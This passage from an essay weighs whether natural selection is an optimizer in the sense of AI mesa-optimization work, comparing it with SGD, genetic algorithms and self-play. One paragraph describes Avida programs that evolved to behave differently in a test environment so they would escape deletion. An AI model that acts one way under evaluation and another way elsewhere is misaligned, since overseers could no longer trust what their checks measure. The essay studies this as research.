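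Avida's designers can also add coded rewards. In a 2003 paper, *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues rewarded self-copying programs for performing nine logical operations on numbers. The simplest operations doubled a program's processing speed. The hardest, EQU, which checks whether two binary numbers match digit by digit, multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, apparently because nothing favoured the simpler operations it could build on.

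The table of rewards is an explicit representation by almost any standard, and editing it changes what evolves. But you can't tell from the table alone which programs will reproduce. A reward gives a program more processing time, which helps only if the program uses the time to copy itself. Suppose one program copies itself in 200 instructions, and another of the same length has doubled its speed by performing a simple operation. The second will spread faster than the first if it needs 300 instructions to make a copy, but more slowly if it needs 500.

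Removing the objective affects these systems differently. Without a loss function, SGD has no slope to follow and stops. If every reward is zero, a REINFORCE learner with no baseline never changes. A genetic algorithm that gives every string the same score keeps producing new generations, but the strings change only at random. If researchers delete every reward from Avida, however, selection continues, and programs that copy themselves faster still replace slower ones. The rewards therefore add an explicit objective to a criterion that already works without one.

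*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which Ofria co-wrote, describes his attempt to control that underlying criterion directly by blocking mutations that made programs copy faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, Avida measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs used in the test, while still copying quickly elsewhere. This was an unusual case in which part of the system calculated a number close to fitness and acted on it, and selection favoured programs that evaded the test.

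The criterion includes more than copying speed. Grimmer mentions experiments in Avida in which high mutation rates favoured programs that could withstand mutations over those with the highest fitness. A fast copier whose offspring are mostly broken can lose to a slower one whose offspring nearly all work. Qiu and colleagues propose a similar explanation for why their method avoided meaningless answers, which is that a candidate does well only if its close variants also do well.

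The table below compares these cases on each requirement of the 2019 definition except a space of candidates, which they all have.

| Case | Clear boundary | Compares rival candidates | Explicitly represented objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Yes | No | Yes, the loss function |
| REINFORCE in a computer game | Yes | No, it tries outputs one at a time | Only if the game is part of the system |
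| Reinforcement learning with live raters | Only without the raters | No, it tries outputs one at a time | Only in the raters' heads, if at all |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Yes | No, it scores outputs but keeps one model | Yes, the reward model |
| Genetic algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes, the fitness score |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | Yes, then blends them | Yes, the reward function |
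| Methodical breeding | Fairly clear, if it includes the breeder | Yes | Yes, in the breeder's head |
| Unconscious selection by owners | Less clear | Yes | For individual animals, but not for the breed |
| Avida with rewards | Yes | Yes | For the rewarded operations, but not for copying |
| Tierra | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural selection in a wood | No | Yes | No |

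## Whether natural selection has one definite criterion

A criterion can be definite even if nothing represents it, just as one of ten stones is the heaviest whether or not anybody has weighed them. But two arguments imply that natural selection has no definite criterion. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nothing could determine which of an organism's traits selection favours. Stephen Fowler argued that selection can cycle, which a process with a single fixed target should not do. If either is right, the looser wording in Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper does not help show that natural selection is an optimizer. The paper describes the base objective as "whatever criterion" the base optimizer uses, which still assumes there is a criterion.

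### Frogs, flies and black dots

Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, discusses a frog that snaps at flies. Frogs that do this eat better and leave more offspring, so natural selection seems to have favoured snapping at flies. But suppose every small black dot drifting past the frog is a fly. A frog that snaps at black dots then catches just as many flies and leaves just as many offspring as one that snaps at flies, so it is hard to say which behaviour selection favoured.

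The puzzle depends on the word "for". The frogs that catch flies are the same frogs that catch black dots, so picking out one group picks out the other. But a person can pick frogs *for* catching flies without picking them for catching dots. Fodor takes the difference to lie in what would happen if some black dots were not flies. If selection favoured frogs for snapping at flies, frogs that snap at any black dot would lose their advantage in a pond where most of the dots were airgun pellets.

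He could think of only two things that might make a claim of this kind true, and one is a mind. Granny breeds zinnias to sell, and the ones that fetch the best prices happen to have the most elaborate roots. She is still selecting for price, because that is what she has in mind, and she would choose the most valuable flowers even if they had short roots or none. Natural selection has no mind, and the "Mother Nature" that writers sometimes put in Granny's place does not exist.

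The other is a law of nature. A law that creatures with one trait outcompete creatures with another would hold in imaginary ponds as well as real ones. Fodor doubts that there are any such laws, because the value of a trait depends so much on circumstances. Being green helps an animal on a green background, unless it also hides the animal from possible mates. He doesn't think such cases are exceptions to a rule that holds when all else is equal. For example, there is no more reason to think that big creatures do better than small ones, all else being equal, than to think the opposite, since the world is full of both. He concludes that without a mind or a law, the theory of natural selection can't explain why creatures have the traits they have.

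Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010) expanded the argument into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong*. They accept that species descend from common ancestors and doubt only that natural selection explains how they evolved. They contrast natural selection with breeding. People who bred animals for wool, milk or muscle also got floppy ears and curly tails, but we can ask the breeders which traits they wanted.

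### A toy that sorts balls

According to Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, there is selection *for* a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, so the same organisms have both traits. If hearts spread because pumping blood keeps organisms alive, both traits become more common, and there has been selection *of* both but selection *for* pumping only.

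He illustrates this with a toy that contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green ones. It also contains several discs, each with smaller holes than the one above. When someone shakes the toy, the green balls end up at the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. They would still reach the bottom if they were painted blue, and so would a red ball if it were filed down enough.

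Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that what a sieve selects for depends on its user. A cook sieving flour wants the smallest particles, and a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. Sober agrees that someone has to stipulate whether reaching the bottom of his sorting toy counts as winning. But whichever way the user decides, the balls that reach the bottom get there because of their size, not their colour. He adds that natural selection needs no such stipulation, because it favours traits that enhance survival and reproduction over traits that reduce them.

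In a note to his earlier paper, Fodor discusses a filter with round holes that lets through round red pebbles and stops square ones of other colours. He concedes that a round green pebble would have passed, and says that the structure of the mechanism makes this true, with no need for a law of selection. So something other than a mind or a law can separate two traits that always occur together. A wood has a structure too, including the colour of the bark and the eyesight of the birds. Fodor treats the filter differently because it would sort a single pebble just as well, whereas natural selection involves competition. Competition does distinguish the two cases, but it affects whether a variant spreads, not which of its traits is responsible.

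Godfrey-Smith replies in *It Got Eaten* with the example of a single death. Suppose that an animal's outer colour always goes with the colour of some hidden internal part. A predator spots a badly camouflaged animal and eats it. The outer colour contributed to the death and the inner colour did not, and a biologist can find this out by studying how the animal lives, without any theory of evolution. If outer colour can contribute to one death in this way, it can contribute to a thousand, and if the survivors then pass on their colour, that is natural selection. On this view, the claim that the survivors would have done equally well with a different inner colour only summarises what biologists have learned about causes.

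Ned Block and Philip Kitcher, two other philosophers who reviewed the book, also appealed to causes. Dark wings, unlike other traits that happen to come with them, protect moths from birds on sooty bark. Researchers can often test such claims. Sober describes how geneticists can disable one of two genes that always occur together, then the other, then both, and compare how well the animals survive and reproduce.

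Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answered in the paperback edition that they had never denied any of this. They agree that there is a fact about which trait causes success, and that scientists can discover it. But they argue that *natural selection* can't, because it can't run experiments or look inside an animal. It can only respond to correlations, and two traits that always occur together have the same correlation with success. This argument treats selection as an investigator trying to answer a question. As Godfrey-Smith points out, selection has nothing more to do once a trait has caused some animals to leave more offspring than others.

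They also have a better objection, that the definition is circular. If "selected for" simply means "causes reproductive success", then being selected for can't explain a trait's success, any more than being a bachelor explains why John is unmarried. This objection probably fails because the cause belongs to an earlier generation than the thing it explains. Dark wings saved moths in one generation, and moths in later generations are dark because the survivors passed on their alleles. This isn't true by definition, since if wing colour had not been heritable, dark wings would have saved just as many moths, but the survivors' offspring would have been no darker.

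### What a written rule settles

Causes therefore give natural selection a fairly definite criterion in a particular wood, though a less definite one than a written rule would. An animal's outer colour is easy to separate from its inner colour because they are different parts of the animal. The frog is a harder case because "snaps at flies" and "snaps at black dots" describe the same movements. The causal explanation includes both that the frog reacts to the look of a small dark thing and that reacting benefits the frog because the thing is food.

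The moths raise the same difficulty. In a sooty wood, we can say that selection favours dark wings or that it favours wings that match the bark. Both descriptions pick out the same moths until the soot goes, and there is no written standard to show which one is right. Sotala's point that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait does not settle the question, because the moths' fitness is the same under either description.

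When an objective is written down, we can consult it. In Hubinger's maze example, the model that heads for the green arrow and the one that heads for the exit earn the same reward in training. But the reward function is defined by the exit, not the arrow, so it determines what each model would score even in a maze that nobody has built. It plays the same role as Granny's interest in money in the zinnia example. Similarly, a loss function gives a score to any network an engineer runs it on, including networks that no training run would reach.

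The wood also partly determines how moths that never hatched would have fared. A bright orange moth would be easy to see on black bark, and birds would probably eat it. But calculating its fitness requires specifying much more, such as which birds are present and how many other orange moths they have already tried. An engineer also has to specify the data before computing a network's loss. Once the data is fixed, though, the loss usually doesn't depend on which other networks exist, whereas a moth's fitness may well depend on the other moths.

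While arguing that selection does have laws, Sober illustrates this dependence with an example that the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Suppose a population has 60 males and 40 females, which mate at random and produce 120 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average two offspring each and the females three. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, a parent who produces only daughters can expect more grandchildren than a parent who produces only sons. Selection will then favour producing daughters, whereas it will favour producing sons in a population with more females than males.

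This generalization applies to both moths and lizards, and it covers populations that have never existed. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply to Sober that a law about which traits win would have to treat every kind of creature and every kind of environment separately. They mention that more than ten thousand species share Central Park. Their reply is persuasive for traits such as size. Fisher's model avoids the problem by leaving out nearly everything about the animals except their sex. But it also shows that the value of producing daughters depends on what the rest of the population is doing.

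### Fisher's theorem

Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and it makes trouble for the most obvious proposal for a single criterion, which is the average fitness of the population. Fisher seemed to support that proposal with what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It states that the rate of increase in fitness at any time equals the genetic variance in fitness at that time. (Strictly, it is the additive part of the variance, which comes from the separate effects of individual genes.)

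The simplest version applies to organisms that reproduce without sex, in separate generations, with a fixed fitness for each type. The formula for the breeder's moths applies to these types as well, and a little algebra then gives

new mean = old mean + variance / old mean

If half the population leave three offspring each and half leave four, the mean is 3.5 and the variance is 0.25. In the next generation the mean rises by the variance divided by the mean, 0.25/3.5, to about 3.57. Because a variance can't be negative, the mean never falls, and it stops rising only when every surviving type has the same fitness. This looks very much like hill climbing on mean fitness.

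The fitness landscape stays fixed only if each type's fitness does, and proofs that selection resembles gradient descent make the same assumption. In nature, fitness changes as the climate shifts, predators learn, and rivals evolve. Fisher wrote that "deterioration of the environment" works against the gains from selection. Since the geneticist George Price reanalysed Fisher's fundamental theorem in 1972, many specialists have read it as covering only the part of the change in mean fitness that selection would produce if each gene's effects on fitness stayed the same. Read this way, the theorem holds very widely, but it does not predict that mean fitness will rise.

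Sober makes a related point against Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini, who wrote that evolutionary theory expects fitness generally to increase. Selection replaces less fit traits with fitter ones, but the average number of offspring per parent often cannot keep rising from one generation to the next, if only because food and space run out.

### A population that selection makes worse off

Selection can also push mean fitness down by itself, with no change in the climate or the predators. Suppose each organism interacts with one other, chosen at random, and is either a cooperator or a defector. Two cooperators leave three offspring each. Two defectors leave one each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator leaves none and the defector leaves five. If p is the share of cooperators in the population, then

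fitness of a cooperator = 3p

fitness of a defector = 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

A defector's fitness is always higher than a cooperator's, by 1 + p. Mean fitness is 1 + 3p − p², which is 3 when everyone cooperates and 1 when nobody does. If the population starts with 90 per cent cooperators and both types breed true, it changes as follows.

| Generation | Cooperators | Fitness of a cooperator | Fitness of a defector | Mean fitness |
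|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

At every step, the fitter type spreads and the average organism gets worse off. By the end, even the defectors leave far fewer offspring than the cooperators did at the start.

The example also shows how Fisher's theorem can hold while mean fitness falls. In a population that is half cooperators, cooperators have a fitness of 1.5 and defectors 3, so the mean is 2.25. After one generation, only a third are cooperators. Had the two fitnesses stayed the same, the mean would have risen by 0.25 to 2.5, which is the increase the theorem requires (the variance in fitness, 0.5625, divided by the mean, 2.25). But with fewer cooperators to work with or exploit, a cooperator's fitness drops to 1 and a defector's to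 about 2.33, so the actual mean falls to about 1.89.

Trees may have evolved in a similar way. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, so bushes with trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all spend energy on wood and shade one another, and each produces less fruit than the original bushes did.

Natural selection does not, in general, maximize mean fitness, but it could still have some other definite criterion. Defectors beat cooperators at every frequency, so selection favors defectors until they replace the cooperators. A function that scores defectors 1 and cooperators 0 would correctly predict which type wins, but only because the ranking never changes.

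### Lizards that beat one another in a circle

Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive and take over large territories, often at the expense of blue males. Blue males guard their mates closely, which keeps yellow males away. Yellow males look like females and slip into the territories of orange males, who have too much ground to watch. When the biologists Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively followed a Californian population in the early 1990s, the most successful colour changed from blue to orange to yellow and back to blue over about six years.

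No single score can rank these colours. If orange scores higher than blue, blue higher than yellow, and yellow higher than orange, then orange scores higher than itself. Scoring whole populations instead of single colours doesn't help. If selection raised the score at every step, a population that returned to an earlier mix of colours would need a higher score than the same mix had before.

To illustrate the cycle with invented numbers, let each colour's fitness be 2, plus the share of males it beats, minus the share that beat it. Suppose 60 per cent of the males are orange, 30 per cent yellow and 10 per cent blue. Orange males then have a fitness of 2 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 1.8, blue males 1.7 and yellow males 2.5, so yellow spreads. Once yellow is common enough, blue does best, and then orange. Selection keeps changing the mix of colours, but the mean fitness is always exactly 2.

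Fowler says that evolution is not "conservative", in the physicist's sense. A field of forces is conservative if one can think of it as the slope of some landscape. A ball rolling down a mountainside with plenty of friction, for example, keeps getting lower until it comes to rest in a hollow. Fowler contrasts this with the Lazy River, a theme-park ride where underwater fans push people on floats round a loop. At each point, the current pushes the float in a definite direction, as a slope would. But no landscape could have these slopes, because it would have to go downhill all the way round the loop and still end at the height where it began.

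Bacteria can go through a similar cycle. A strain that makes a poison and its antidote kills its rivals and takes over. Once every survivor is immune, making the poison wastes energy, so strains that make only the antidote do better. When the poison has become rare, making the antidote wastes energy too, and bacteria that make neither take over. These are vulnerable to the original strain.

### Programs that train against themselves

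Processes with an explicit objective can behave this way too, which weakens Fowler's argument against natural selection. In AlphaZero's self-play, the best way to play keeps changing, although the objective is always checkmate. The commenter who raised this example thought one could equally say that evolution's objective is always inclusive genetic fitness. AlphaZero became extremely good at chess instead of getting stuck in a loop, but the commenter considered this an interesting discovery about its training, not something the set-up guarantees. Fowler accepted that similar training on a different game could get stuck.

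Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by always training to beat its own latest version. If it starts with rock, it will switch to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, even though the complete rules for who wins are written in its code and never change.

Another commenter gave an example from real machine learning. In a generative adversarial network, one network (the generator) makes fake data, such as images, and a second (the discriminator) learns to tell them from real ones. Sometimes the generator finds one output that fools the discriminator and produces nothing else. The discriminator learns to reject it, the generator switches to another, and eventually the generator returns to the first. Fowler describes how training on human ratings could cycle in the same way. If people who have just read dense scientific prose prefer something lighter, and people who have just read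 light prose prefer something more formal, a language model trained on their ratings could swing back and forth between the two styles.

In all these cases there is a fixed rule for scoring candidates, but the score depends on more than the candidate. The rules of chess determine who won a particular game, but they don't give a player a score that is independent of the opponent. Similarly, how many offspring a male lizard can expect depends on the other males' throat colours as well as his own. If an objective function must rank candidates without reference to their rivals, then natural selection often lacks one, but so does training by self-play, which by Fowler's own account should fit any reasonable definition of optimization.

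Fowler still thought it wrong to call a target "internally represented" if it depends on the state of the population. This seems right for natural selection, but not because its target changes. AlphaZero represents its rules internally even though what counts as good play depends on the opponent, and natural selection would lack a represented objective even if every moth's fitness stayed the same.

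Another reply to Fowler is that selection optimizes locally, even if it has no overall target. When conditions change slowly, the variation in each generation serves as a test of small changes, and the population moves toward those that help. The commenter who argued this cited coelacanths and horseshoe crabs as animals that seem to have reached very stable designs, and compared a change in environment to a change in training data partway through a run, where the cost function stays the same but favours different parameters.

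This works well for moths on sooty bark, at least while the birds' habits stay the same. It works less well for the lizards, because other lizards are a large part of each male's environment. Their colours change as fast as selection acts, so the environment never stays the same long enough for the population to reach the top of a hill. The cooperators and defectors do reach a resting point, but it is the worst one for the population as a whole.

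### Whether organisms maximize what selection does not

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to defend the idea of maximization by treating the individual organism as the maximizer. Many biologists study animals as if each were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, and they often predict behaviour successfully. In a series of papers he calls the Formal Darwinism project, Grafen proves several links between a mathematical description of how gene frequencies change under selection and a description of an individual choosing the strategy with the highest expected fitness from a set of possible strategies. For example, if every individual is using the best strategy, selection is not expected to change any gene's frequency, and no possible alternative strategy could spread. Conversely, if both of those conditions hold, every individual is using the best strategy.

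Grafen thinks these links justify treating organisms as if they were maximizing their fitness. His argument doesn't require mean fitness to rise. In the example above, a defector is doing the best it can in its circumstances, even when nearly everyone is a defector and mean fitness has fallen close to 1.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that neither Grafen's links nor the modern reading of Fisher's theorem establishes a maximization principle that matters much to biology. The theorem covers only part of the change in fitness. The links describe a population that has already reached the best strategy, but they do not show that selection will take it there.

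Sickle-cell disease shows how large that gap can be. People with one copy of the sickle-cell allele have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies are seriously ill. Suppose that in a malarial region, people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with none 0.9, and people with two 0.2. The allele settles at a frequency of one in nine. Both alleles then do equally well on average, so selection no longer changes their frequencies. Yet only about 20 per cent of people have the fittest combination, while about 79 per cent have no copy and a little over 1 per cent have two. Grafen's links allow for this, because a new gene that gave everyone the carriers' protection could still spread. But selection can't favour such a gene until it arises, and in the meantime most of the population stays below the maximum.

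Grafen and Birch are to some extent answering different questions. Grafen asks whether biologists may reason about an organism as though it had an objective, and his results give them some support. Birch asks whether selection reliably produces organisms that do as well as they could, and it doesn't. Birch's objection matters more to whether selection is itself an optimizer, because in Grafen's account it is the moth that behaves like a maximizer. The process that shaped the moth appears only in the equations for gene frequencies, which contain no objective.

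Birch doubts that theory alone will supply a maximization principle that covers all of natural selection. He suggests looking instead for principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether those conditions held when a particular trait evolved. For wing colour in moths, we would check whether birds hunted in much the same way however common each colour was. If they did, a fixed ranking of colours describes what selection favoured while the soot lasted. No fixed ranking describes what selection favours for throat colour in side-blotched lizards.

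## Proofs that selection and gradient descent make similar updates

Where a fixed ranking describes what selection favours, as it may for wing colour in moths, a programmer could write the same ranking into a training program. If the program and selection then made the same changes, it might not matter that only the program represents the objective. The commenter who imagined two machines making identical updates assumed such a case. Several researchers have since proved that simple models of selection move, on average, in the direction gradient descent would take, but how much else the two processes share depends heavily on the model.

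### A mutant against a clone

Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI safety, published a short proof in 2022. In his model, a parent divides into a perfect clone and a mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent. The genome is a list of numbers, x. A mutation adds a small random change, ε, which is equally likely to point in any direction. A function f scores each genome. The mutant becomes the next parent with probability S, which depends on how far its score exceeds the clone's and never decreases as that difference grows.

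The genome changes only when a mutant wins. Among the winners, the probability of a given mutation depends on how often it arises, p(ε), and how often it wins:

P(ε) = p(ε) × S(f(x + ε) − f(x)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the mutation is small, the difference in score is roughly the mutation times the slope:

f(x + ε) − f(x) ≈ ε · ∇f

Here ∇f is the gradient, which lists the slope of f for each number in the genome, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If S changes smoothly, it is close to a straight line for small differences in score:

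S(ε · ∇f) ≈ a + b(ε · ∇f)

A mutant with no advantage wins with probability a, and b is the rate at which this probability rises with the advantage. The average step is then

E[step] ≈ (1/Z) × E[ε(a + b(ε · ∇f))] = (1/Z) × (a E[ε] + b E[ε(ε · ∇f)])

where E is the average over all the mutations that arise. Every mutation is as likely as its opposite, so E[ε] is zero and Z is approximately a. The entries of ε are uncorrelated and each has the same variance, σ², so E[ε(ε · ∇f)] is σ²∇f. This leaves

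E[step] ≈ (b/a) σ² ∇f

So the genome moves up the gradient on average, with a learning rate of (b/a)σ². Sourbut's own proof does not require S to be smooth. He uses the symmetry of the mutations to show that the average step points along the gradient, but he does not determine the step's length.

Nothing in the process has to calculate f or its gradient. Birds that more often eat the paler of two moths would be enough.

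Suppose a moth's score rises by 2 for each unit of wing darkness and by 1 for each unit of wing length. Each mutation moves both traits up or down by 0.1, and a mutant with an advantage of d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

| Darkness | Length | Change in score | Chance of beating the clone | Share of winning mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | 57.4% | 28.7% |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 52.5% | 26.2% |
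| −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 47.5% | 23.8% |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 42.6% | 21.3% |

The average winning mutant is darker by 0.0099 and longer by 0.0049, close to the 0.01 and 0.005 that the formula gives. Darkness rises about twice as fast as length because its slope is twice as steep. (Four diagonal mutations are not symmetric in every direction, but they are uncorrelated and equally variable, which is all the first-order version needs.)

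A single lineage looks much less like gradient ascent. More than a fifth of the winning mutants are worse on both traits. Darkness moves up or down by 0.1 at each step but rises by only about 0.01 on average, so the steady progress takes about 100 steps to match the random wandering.

### Six assumptions

Sourbut lists six simplifying assumptions and says that none of them is wholly true of real natural selection.

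| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The scoring function is fixed | Each step can follow a different slope, and a population can go in circles, as the lizards do |
| The genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers | There is no exact gradient, only differences between one DNA sequence and another |
| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | The average step tilts toward directions in which mutations are larger or more common |
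| Mutations are vanishingly small | The step also depends on how the slope changes nearby, so the match is only approximate |
| The population is a single parent or its two offspring | Several mutants can compete at once, and the outcome depends on more than two scores |
| Lineages do not exchange genes | Offspring can combine mutations from different ancestors |

The first assumption probably matters most. Sourbut suggests that natural selection is like SGD locally but is more like a population of programs that train by playing one another over longer periods.

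He can relax the last two assumptions. The proof still works for a larger population if each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one arises. S is then the mutation's chance of spreading to everyone. He also sketches a version in which many mutations circulate at once and organisms mix their genes so thoroughly that each mutation spreads or disappears according to its own effects. This version is closer to how moths evolve, since they mate, but it means the population can never split into two species.

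The assumption about continuous numbers may be less of a problem than it looks. Grimmer points out that geneticists have long described evolving traits with continuous mathematics. For example, in an equation Russell Lande published in the 1970s, a population's average traits move up a gradient of fitness.

### The dispute over "equivalence"

Sourbut called his result a proof of mathematical equivalence, but the commenter nostalgebraist objected that the details don't match. In SGD, the noise comes from the random choice of data, which can push several parameters in the same direction at once. Suppose a model multiplies its input by u + v. Every example pushes u and v by exactly the same amount, so they rise and fall together even when the average gradient is zero and the parameters only jitter. In Sourbut's model, a mutant with u slightly up and v slightly down is as likely to win as one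 with both slightly up, so u and v change independently.

The steps also differ in length. SGD multiplies the gradient by a learning rate that does not depend on steepness, but Sourbut had shown only that selection's average step grows with steepness, not that it grows in proportion. nostalgebraist asked when the learning rate would be constant. One answer, from the expansion above, is that the chance of winning must rise smoothly as the advantage passes through zero, and the mutations must be small enough for the straight-line approximation to be accurate. If the better candidate always wins instead, the average step is just as long on a gentle slope as on a steep one.

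Nostalgebraist also didn't recognize the model's selection as the kind biologists study. In the model, one candidate replaces the parent and the other vanishes, and f is a cause of winning rather than a measure of reproductive success. Sourbut replied that f matches an older meaning of "fitness", how well suited an organism is to its surroundings.

nostalgebraist also thought it unsurprising that the gradient appears at all. The mutations have no preferred direction, so any direction in the average step has to come from f, and in a tiny region the gradient is the only direction f has. By this standard, almost any optimizer that doesn't calculate curvature is equivalent to gradient descent. This seems right. It makes the result more secure, because it will survive many changes to the model, but it also means that the result says little about natural selection in particular.

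Sourbut answered the point about noise by suggesting that the environment could vary. If wet years favoured dark, long wings and dry years favoured pale, short ones, the two traits would tend to change together. He considered step size a minor detail, since engineers often modify SGD's steps, and doubted that such differences affect the conclusions people want to draw. nostalgebraist replied that engineers keep inventing new variants of SGD because the differences matter.

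In a later review of his post, Sourbut acknowledged that he had paid little attention to step size or the distribution of the noise. He now placed his models in the broad class of stochastic gradient methods, and accepted that calling them "SGD" without qualification might mislead. He added that all the models were still far from real biological natural selection.

Sourbut's proof covers only the average step, so two runs of his model from the same genome will usually end in different places. *Genes did misalignment first*, an essay on what evolution might teach people about AI alignment, goes further than he did by describing his conditions as ones where "the same inputs will lead to the same outputs".

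### Mutating neural networks

While writing up his proof, Sourbut found that physicists and chemists had already reached a similar result for neural networks. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2021) analyses a procedure in which a program adds a small random number, with variance σ², to every parameter of a single network and calculates the new loss. The program keeps the mutated network if the loss has not risen. If the loss has risen by ΔU, it keeps the mutated network with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β makes the test stricter. When the mutations are small, the network moves down the gradient with an average learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise.

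The one-parameter model from the earlier example started at w = 1, where the slope of the loss is −16. With β = 1 and mutations of 0.001 up or down, the program keeps every upward mutation and about 98.4 per cent of the downward ones, so w increases by an average of about 0.000008 per attempt. At this rate, mutation would need about 100,000 attempts to move w by 0.8, which SGD did in one step.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on a network with 7,489 parameters that had to reproduce a sine curve. They used the strictest rule, which never accepts a higher loss, and compared it with a form of gradient descent whose steps are the same length however steep the slope. Individual runs scattered around the gradient descent result, but each parameter's average over 100 runs was close to its value under gradient descent. When mutations were large enough, the averages no longer matched gradient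 descent.

*Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) extends the result to a program that makes several mutants of one parent and keeps the best mutant, or the parent if no mutant is better. The program is slower than gradient descent because the mutations also move the network sideways across the slope. The slowdown depends on roughly how many directions the loss curves in, not on the total number of parameters.

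Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, started instead from a population genetics model by John Gillespie and Allen Orr. In that model, selection is strong and mutations are rare, so each mutation is tested by itself and has time to spread. Their version for networks tries many random changes of limited size and applies the best one. They proved that on a smooth loss surface, the best change approaches the SGD step for the same batch of data as the changes get smaller and the number tried grows toward infinity.

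The difficulty is the number of random changes required. In three dimensions, about one random direction in 15 is within 30 degrees of the gradient, but in 100 dimensions only about one in 10³¹ is. Yet with 20 random changes per step, the algorithm trained a network of 9,854 parameters to classify handwritten digits with over 60 per cent accuracy in 800 steps.

Kucharavy and colleagues explain this by noting that SGD's own steps vary widely. With batches of four images, the most common angle between two possible steps was about 80 degrees, which means many quite different directions lead to a better network. This is a good reason to expect mutation and selection to work, but it weakens the claim that they make the same updates as SGD, because the directions of the successful changes differed from one another as much as those of random changes do.

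The programs in these papers calculate each candidate's loss, so they represent an objective but not a gradient. Sourbut's model doesn't need a represented objective either, because a physical contest can decide which candidate wins.

### Force, metric, bias and noise

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, compares the two processes in another way. Instead of proving that a particular model of selection follows the gradient, he writes selection and many learning algorithms in the same form:

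Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Δθ is the change in a trait or parameter, or in its average over a population. The force, f, is how steeply performance rises as the trait or parameter increases, and the metric, M, determines how far a given force moves it. The bias, b, covers changes from other sources, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. In SGD, M is the learning rate, f points down the loss, and ξ comes from the random batches. Newton's method sets M from the curvature of the loss.

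For natural selection, M is the trait's variance in the population. The Price equation divides any change in a population's average trait into parts. The part that comes from differences in reproduction equals the covariance of the trait with relative fitness, which is fitness divided by the population's average fitness. This covariance equals the trait's variance times f, the slope of the straight line that best predicts relative fitness from the trait.

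Suppose half the moths have a wing darkness of 0.4 and leave three offspring each, and the other half have 0.6 and leave four. If the offspring resemble their parents exactly, average darkness rises from 0.5 to 3.6/7, or about 0.514. The variance is 0.01 and the slope is about 1.43, so their product is the same rise of 0.014. As a population narrows toward a single point, this slope becomes an ordinary gradient.

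Frank acknowledges that at this stage the law is "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". Relative fitness in the Price equation is calculated from what actually happened, whatever the cause. If a storm killed moths at random and the numbers of offspring happened to come out the same, M and f would be the same too. As with the equations for the breeder's moths, the fact that the law fits is not evidence that selection has an objective.

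He also distinguishes nature, where frequencies change and the rule behind the change is hidden, from most learning algorithms, which start with a performance function as the rule and calculate the change from it. So the original difference between the wood and the training program remains, even though they share an equation.

### Noise from following part of a population

Grimmer objects that Frank's law classifies algorithms but can't show which of them an evolving population could carry out, partly because Frank simply adds the noise term. He also objects that Whitelam and colleagues took their acceptance rule from physics. His own derivation starts with an asexual population whose genotypes are lists of numbers, and follows one lineage as a small cloud of genotypes. In each generation, to a first approximation:

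new mean = old mean + σ² × gradient of log fitness

new variance = σ² + μ²

σ² is the variance of the cloud and μ² is the variance that mutation adds. Selection has nothing to work on in a cloud with no variance, and more variance lets it move the mean farther, so σ² acts as the learning rate.

Mutation keeps widening the cloud until the approximation fails. To prevent this, a researcher can follow a smaller part of the cloud, chosen at random. Its centre will usually be some distance from the centre of the whole, and the variance of that random offset equals the variance the researcher gave up. Grimmer calls the result the noise relation:

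noise variance = μ² − (new σ² − old σ²)

If μ² is 0.001 and the learning rate is constant, the noise variance is also 0.001. Cutting the learning rate from 0.010 to 0.008 raises the noise variance to 0.003 for that step. The learning rate can't rise by more than 0.001 per generation, because the noise variance would then be negative.

SGD with this noise added accurately simulates an evolving lineage, provided the cloud is small compared with the distance over which the slope of fitness changes noticeably. The random batches correspond to an environment that changes between generations, much as Sourbut suggested in his reply. Grimmer also obtains methods with a different learning rate in each direction by stretching the cloud in some directions, and a form of Newton's method by making the cloud larger.

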